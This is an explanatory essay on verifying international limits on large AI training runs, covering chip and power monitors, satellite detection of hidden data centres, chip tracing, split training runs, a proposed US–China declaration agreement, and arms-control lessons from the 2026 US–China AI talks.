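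An alarm means only that a chip is doing something undeclared. In Kimpson's test, non-AI work set off the monitor 99.8 percent of the time. False alarms could be a burden at a large site. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. However, one false alarm is not enough to establish a rate, and the chip was idle for most of those hours. Inspectors could concentrate on alarms that many chips raise together, since a large run has to use many chips. But nobody has shown that the method works on a cluster. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and did not test an operator who adapts to the monitor.

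Power readings are much weaker evidence of how many operations a machine performed. The energy per operation varies with the number format and the data, so machines can use the same amount of electricity while doing very different amounts of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured Nvidia A100s for *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) and concluded that a meter alone could miss hidden work equal to at least 41 percent of a machine's capacity. If the verifier could also repeat the declared work under tightly restricted conditions, the figure fell to about 6 percent. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 6 percent of a month's peak capacity is about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, 15 times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

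A meter outside the building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Training on many chips makes a site's power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes simulations in which a detector that followed this rhythm caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective disguise hid training in most five-minute stretches, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the runs that used it. In small experiments, the disguise also roughly doubled or tripled the compute needed for the same result, and sometimes did worse. The detection rates still need to be confirmed at a real data centre.

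### Bandwidth limits, chip security and inspectors

A monitor can also make large training runs impractical by restricting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can still carry answers to users, because text takes up little space, but it would delay the weight updates that chips in different groups must exchange to train a model together.

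A group of chips generating 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs to send only 0.4 megabytes a second, well under a limit of 10 megabytes a second. At that limit, sending one full set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take more than five and a half hours, because the set is 200 gigabytes. An ordinary training run exchanges updates every few seconds. The limit would not stop the group from training a model by itself, but 128 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed would need about 230 days to perform 10^24 operations. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any of the operator's code.

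Chips could also provide evidence of their own use. Some already block unapproved software at startup or can produce proof of which program they are running. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give the clearest view of what a chip did, but each government would have to trust hardware that a rival's companies may have designed. Someone with physical access to a chip can also attack its defences. Scher and Thiergart favour putting a secure processor beside each chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

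Until such devices work, governments would have to rely more on people. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also need no new technology, but a government can weaken them by choosing loyal staff and limiting how many people know about a violation. If inspectors still cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that they switch the chips off and verify that they stay off. This is reliable but also stops legitimate work, so operators who follow the rules have a reason to accept closer monitoring instead. That monitoring could reveal commercial and military secrets.

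### Looking for hidden data centres

None of these methods helps with a building that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, and that detection becomes much harder below that.

The most visible clue is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but gives off so much heat that it usually needs cooling towers or large water chillers. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers is suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

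Electricity records also become less useful for finding smaller data centres. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough that a government could investigate them one by one. It put the number above 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 H100s, at 10,000 to 30,000. Many other businesses use that much power around the clock, and a site that generates its own electricity may not appear in a utility's records.

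The 10-megawatt figure rests on one small test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to show where detection fails. A classifier that recognised half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real boundary could be lower. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

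Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner actively concealed them, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They describe this range as very uncertain. Vibration or noise sensors might confirm suspicions about an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are of little use for searching a country. Tips from builders, suppliers or employees could be more useful, and more people would know about a larger project.

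The limit in megawatts will also correspond to more computing power over time, because newer chips perform more operations per watt. A 10-megawatt building full of newer chips has more capacity than 10,000 H100s.

### Tracing chips to their owners

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, because few companies can make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of them, three companies make the fast memory they use, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors followed each new chip from the factory to a declared site, the chips that could go missing would mainly be those already sold. Tracking new chips also helps at any training threshold, since even a small undeclared cluster needs chips.

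Epoch AI counted 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips worldwide, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some known and some not. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

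Most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary businesses and are scattered among many sites. But if 1 percent of a million chips were in one place, they would form a cluster of 10,000, about the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. For an agreement between the United States and China, the most important untraced chips are the 1.12 million attributed to China but not to a named company. Smuggled chips make any count less certain.

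An inspector can also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch had identified large sites housing only about 15 percent of the chips. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, whereas a treaty could require owners to declare every location. Inspectors could then check each declaration against the sales records to see whether the owner had declared fewer chips than it bought. They would still have to explain any shortfall, because chips break and owners resell or scrap them.

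### How long a hidden cluster needs

The number of chips that a government can hide matters only in relation to the training limit. The table shows how long clusters of H100s take to reach three thresholds at 40 percent of peak speed:

| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years | Resembles ordinary premises |
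| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | Hard to distinguish |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | Good, unless concealed |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Very good, unless concealed |

A cluster of 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, can exceed a limit of 10^24 operations in a month. It would need most of a year to exceed 10^25 and eight years to exceed 10^26. The search methods therefore work fairly well for a limit of 10^26 but badly for one of 10^24, provided nobody conceals large sites. But a hidden site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a month, before the next visit under some inspection systems.

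Outsiders have longer than the run itself to detect it, because the operator must first obtain the chips, build or convert a site and connect the power, and each step may leave evidence. But a finished site can carry out one short run after another. Satellites that photograph a site only after it is finished may have missed the most revealing stage.

Hidden clusters become more dangerous as training methods improve, even if the clusters don't grow. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, then three years from now a cluster of 10,000 H100s will need only 11 days to train a model as capable as one that takes it 290 days today.

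### Runs spread over several sites

A developer can also divide one training run between sites. This used to be impractical over long distances because every chip had to exchange updates after every step. In a newer family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. In published experiments, this cut communication between sites by a factor of several hundred with little or no loss of quality.

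In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used such a method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, with machines on three continents. By the usual formula, the run took about 6 × 10^22 operations. A run of 10^25 operations would be more than 150 times as large, so the example is weak evidence that a developer could train a leading model the same way. But it does weaken the case for bandwidth limits, because a link too slow for ordinary training may be fast enough when machines exchange data only occasionally.

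Inspectors who check one site at a time can miss a training run divided among several sites. Suppose that 50 declared sites each have 10,000 H100s and that inspectors can verify all but 2 percent of the chip-hours. In a month, the unverified chip-hours at each site are enough for about 2 × 10^23 operations, well below a limit of 10^24. Across all 50 sites, they are enough for about 10^25, ten times the limit. An agreement therefore has to limit the unverified total for the whole country as well as for each site.

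The sites may also belong to different companies. If three firms each perform 4 × 10^23 operations on the same model, each is under a limit of 10^24, but the total is 1.2 × 10^24. The rule therefore has to count all operations performed on a model, whichever firm performs them, and inspectors need to compare records from all three firms. Shavit warns that a government could order several companies to contribute a few chips each, which would defeat inspectors who sampled only one company's chips. He would treat all the owners as one large owner and sample from their combined stock, which would require many more inspections.

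Dividing the run still leaves evidence at declared sites. Each site repeats a cycle of training steps that a power meter might detect. The model at one site also changes whenever results arrive from the others, so a transcript of the work done there would not reproduce its saved weights unless it included those results. An inspector who found a mismatch could ask where the unexplained changes came from. If part of the run took place in a country outside the agreement, the inspector might have no right to investigate there.

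At undeclared sites, the inspector has no transcript to compare. Ten hidden buildings with 1,000 H100s each could together perform 10^25 operations in about a month, if the slow links between them slowed the work only slightly, and each would look much like an ordinary commercial building. Scher and Thiergart give this as one reason to track chips rather than data centres. Splitting the cluster makes the buildings harder to find, but the developer still has to acquire 10,000 chips.

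## A US–China agreement to declare large training runs

If two governments cannot verify a ban on large training runs, they might still agree to tell each other about them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through such an agreement between the United States and China. Both countries could still train models of any size, but each would admit monitors in return for advance warning of the other's large training runs. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, offers this as a test case for the lessons of arms control research rather than as a draft treaty.

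### What each side would declare

Each government would declare in advance any training run that would use more than an agreed number of operations on the chips the agreement covers. Monitors would then follow the run. A large run would be a breach if the government did not declare it or kept the monitors out. Daley does not specify the number. He expects the parties to agree beforehand which breaches are significant and what the consequences will be.

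National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter undetected. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive specified reports, compare them with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask for access if something did not match. Countries that host chips for American or Chinese customers would also have to cooperate.

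A duty to declare causes fewer problems than a cap for runs near the threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a developer expects its run to take between 9 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a cap would force it to shrink the run to be sure of complying, whereas a duty to declare would let it report the run and proceed. The parties can also set a high threshold, because they are not trying to limit capabilities. A hidden cluster would take a hundred times as long to cross 10^26 FLOP as to cross 10^24 FLOP, the threshold in MIRI's proposed ban.

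Like a cap, a declaration threshold would go out of date as training methods improve and models use more compute for each answer. Daley defends training compute only as a warning sign that governments could monitor now, and he expects them to change what they monitor as the technology changes.

The warning also has to come early, because discovering a breach cannot undo it once someone has copied the finished model. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. If a dispute over access took 24 days, as the Iran deal allowed, inspectors who asked for access on the first day of the run would arrive when it was more than four-fifths finished. Daley therefore wants evidence during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties that rise in steps, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

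### Evidence that gives away secrets

Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. This problem is worst when a state's own sensors aren't enough and inspectors have to enter sites also used for permitted work.

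To check a large training run against its declaration, monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data they exchange. The same facts show how quickly a country could gather computing power in an emergency, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading company organises its most valuable process.

Even brief summaries reveal more as they accumulate. Regular reports may show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment, and a record of failures may show how reliable a country's chips are. A rival can combine the reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers. It can also keep them and analyse them years later with better AI, so a government has to consider what future systems could infer from the information it discloses.

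Earlier negotiators sometimes reduced the conflict between verification and secrecy by letting the owner remove sensitive parts before an inspection. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, the owner could remove a missile's warhead and guidance system before inspectors watched its destruction. A company can't do quite the same with a training run, because the records that prove the run's size describe the process the company wants to protect. The total amount of compute is often much less sensitive, and Meta published it for its largest Llama 3.1 model. An agreement that required only such totals would be fairly easy to accept if each side could trust the other's figures.

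### The same machines for permitted and forbidden work

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how closely the two are mixed. Missile silos are large, fixed in place and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building that houses it may contain commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. These difficulties help explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing verification system, although its negotiators also quarrelled over trade secrets, export controls and defensive research.

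A large AI cluster falls between the two. It needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power, and it relies on a supply chain of few companies, so it is easier to find than a laboratory with a fermenter. But the same cluster may serve commercial customers and an intelligence agency at different times.

A duty to declare avoids part of this difficulty. Inspectors at a data centre would only have to establish whether a large training run was under way and whether it had been declared, not what the model was for, whereas inspectors who find a fermenter have to work out its purpose. This is still demanding, but measurements can already distinguish training from other work on a single chip with high accuracy.

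Military clusters are harder to cover. A defence ministry would not want foreign monitors near the computers that analyse its intelligence, so it would probably ask for an exemption. It could then train undeclared models there. Moscow used the exemption for space-tracking radars in a similar way at Krasnoyarsk. But without an exemption, either government might refuse to sign.

An Uppsala University analysis of arms control treaties (2026) concludes that reporting duties and agreed triggers would transfer to AI more easily than deep access to systems and training data. Daley's case needs some of both. The declaration would be easier to carry over from arms control than the monitoring that would make a false declaration risky.

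### Three inspections or seven

Any monitoring system leaves some doubt, and governments have to decide how much to accept. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley argues that this decision is political, and he illustrates the point with the 1963 test ban talks.

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have visited some suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Visits would have reassured the inspecting side but also given it a chance to spy. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The talks failed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

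Neither number came from a seismologist's calculation, and a simple model shows why a calculation could not have settled the matter. Suppose that some events each year could be either tests or earthquakes, that inspectors choose at random which ones to visit, and that they always find the evidence when they visit the site of a test.

| Ambiguous events a year | Secret tests among them | Chance that 3 inspections find one | Chance that 7 do |
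|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 100 | 5 | 14% | 31% |
| 20 | 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 | 60% | 92% |

In most rows, seven inspections give about twice the chance of detection that three do, but using better seismometers to cut the ambiguous events from 100 to 20 would have raised it more. The model cannot show whether a 35 percent chance of catching a single test is enough, because that depends on how much one secret test would be worth to the cheating country and how much that country would suffer if caught. Governments can reasonably disagree about both.

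They can also exploit the doubt. A country can weaken the seismic signal of a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a complete ban assumed that this would be easy and treated the remaining possibility of cheating as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity, contain the explosion and hide the other signs. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard of proof followed from the science.

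A compute threshold invites the same argument. A supporter of the agreement could point out that a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to perform 10^26 operations, which leaves time for a satellite or an informer to expose it. An opponent could reply that ten such sites working together might finish in a month. Both calculations are correct, so the parties would have to agree how large an undeclared run the system must detect, how reliably and how soon, and how to add up work spread over several sites.

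Daley proposes testing such objections before anyone uses them for political ends. Teams would try to evade the monitoring under assumptions that both sides had accepted in advance. Their results would be independently replicated, and the ranges of uncertainty would be published. A panel trusted by both sides would keep the evasion methods secret and release only the conclusions. This would help against exaggerated objections, but not if one government distrusted the panel.

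He believes the difficulties also reinforce each other. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use the doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. The dispute over ratifying the 150-kiloton limit followed a similar pattern, but the two governments ended the cycle in 1988 by letting each other's specialists measure a test. Political decisions did as much as better instruments to make that possible, so the cycle is a real danger but not inevitable.

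### Separating the answer from the evidence

Daley's main remedy is a property he calls filterability. A monitoring system should show inspectors only whether a run complied, and the inspected side should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore other information is not enough. Designers would have to state what each device could reveal, limit how long anyone could keep the data, and test how much information leaks when a rival asks many questions or combines the answers with other sources.

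Even yes-or-no answers can reveal the size of a training run if monitors can ask repeated questions. Suppose monitors may ask only whether a run exceeded a certain number of operations. They learn little if that number is always the treaty's threshold. But if they can choose a new number each time, and know that the run took between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, five questions are enough to estimate the total to within about 15 percent. The agreement therefore has to specify which questions monitors may ask, as well as the form of the answers.

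Daley cites recent experiments on minimal disclosure that demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. This supports the idea that designers can measure leakage rather than argue about it. But the experiments did not test a complete inspection system against a government trying to extract secrets, and Daley regards it as conjecture that filterability would hold up in such a test.

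Several designs follow the same principle. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* separates capturing evidence from evaluating it. Network taps would record a cluster's traffic, and the operator would commit to the records so that it could not change them later. Computers with no outside connection would then examine random samples, and a gate would restrict what information left the room holding them. The design could later use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that would put special-purpose devices in each data centre and do the private checking in a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

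An optimistic essay on Lawfare, an American website about law and national security, argues that one government could run an agreed program on its private data and give the other a verifiable result, without either having to expose its secrets. If the cryptography works, this largely addresses the fear that checking a declared run will reveal its secrets. It helps much less with undeclared runs, because a proof about a set of records cannot show that the records cover every chip in the country. The parties would still need to trace chips and search for undeclared sites. The method also cannot stop a rival's intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

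*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and European researchers, examines how governments could take the earlier step of turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, the goal that neither country will surprise the other with a powerful new model might become the claim that the listed chips at a particular site performed no undeclared run above 10^26 operations in March. To make that claim, the parties must define a run, list the chips and decide which numerical precision counts.

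Shih and colleagues divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods, which they treat as complementary. For the claim about March, inspectors might review the site's records, a cryptographic proof might show that the declared work is consistent, and meters might show whether the chips were doing anything else. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. The paper's mixed authorship is encouraging, but the paper does not commit either government.

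### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have agreed to much less than Daley describes. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (United Daily News). At a summit in Washington later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither country has to declare its training runs or admit monitors. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

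The incident channel needs its own threshold. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash. The Chinese commentary *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Wallstreetcn, lists other unanswered questions, including how quickly a government would have to report an incident, what it would have to share, and what would happen if it failed to report.

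Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. A duty to declare training runs would also depend on national law, and Trump rescinded the American order that had required companies to report the largest runs.

*Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post about how AI treaties might fail, warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence and power to enforce national law consistently, let alone a treaty. But it also notes that the IAEA inspects China's civilian nuclear industry alongside Chinese agencies that answer to Party-led ministries. That is a useful precedent for admitting inspectors, though civilian reactors are less sensitive than clusters that may do military work.

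Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding is a capability clause that depends on how a military makes decisions, which outsiders can hardly observe.

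It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, still described it as scheduled for that month.

### Talking first

Some analysts think modest talks are the right place to start. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that Washington and Beijing develop a habit of talking before they face an emergency. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that they exchange technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, without negotiating an arms control deal. It also recommends keeping export controls off the agenda and sending technical experts along with senior officials. According to VOA, Chris McGuire,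 a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear, but that dialogue could still build confidence.

This approach is realistic about what the two governments will accept now, but an incident channel gives no warning of a secret training run that goes as planned. Joint technical tests could connect the two approaches, since officials can run them without accepting any limit. Daley's precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. He thinks AI would require much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises in each country.

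### Why a leading state might refuse

This assumes that both countries want the warning. Daley thinks they might if each expects the other to keep developing AI and neither believes that a small lead would turn into a lasting monopoly. Each would then gain by avoiding surprises and emergency efforts to catch up. But if a large lead brings a permanent advantage, warning helps the country that is behind, because the leader would be giving it time to respond.

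The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, applies a similar argument to US–China relations. It contends that China knows it is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, and so would gain by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. It also rejects the comparison with arms control, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the countries are competing over chips, factories and talent.

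The first objection is stronger against a cap than against an agreement to declare runs, which would not require the United States to slow down. Monitoring could still show China how American companies work, however. The second objection is a good reason not to count models the way treaties count missiles. But Daley's agreement would count operations on large clusters, and the institute says chips are one of the inputs the countries are fighting over.

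How much the leader stands to lose also depends on how sure it is of its lead. A rival's declarations would be valuable to a government that suspects the rival of catching up in secret, perhaps with smuggled or rented chips, but of little use to one that is certain of staying ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks, but that an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A confident leader risks little by talking, but allowing monitors into its data centres could shrink its lead.
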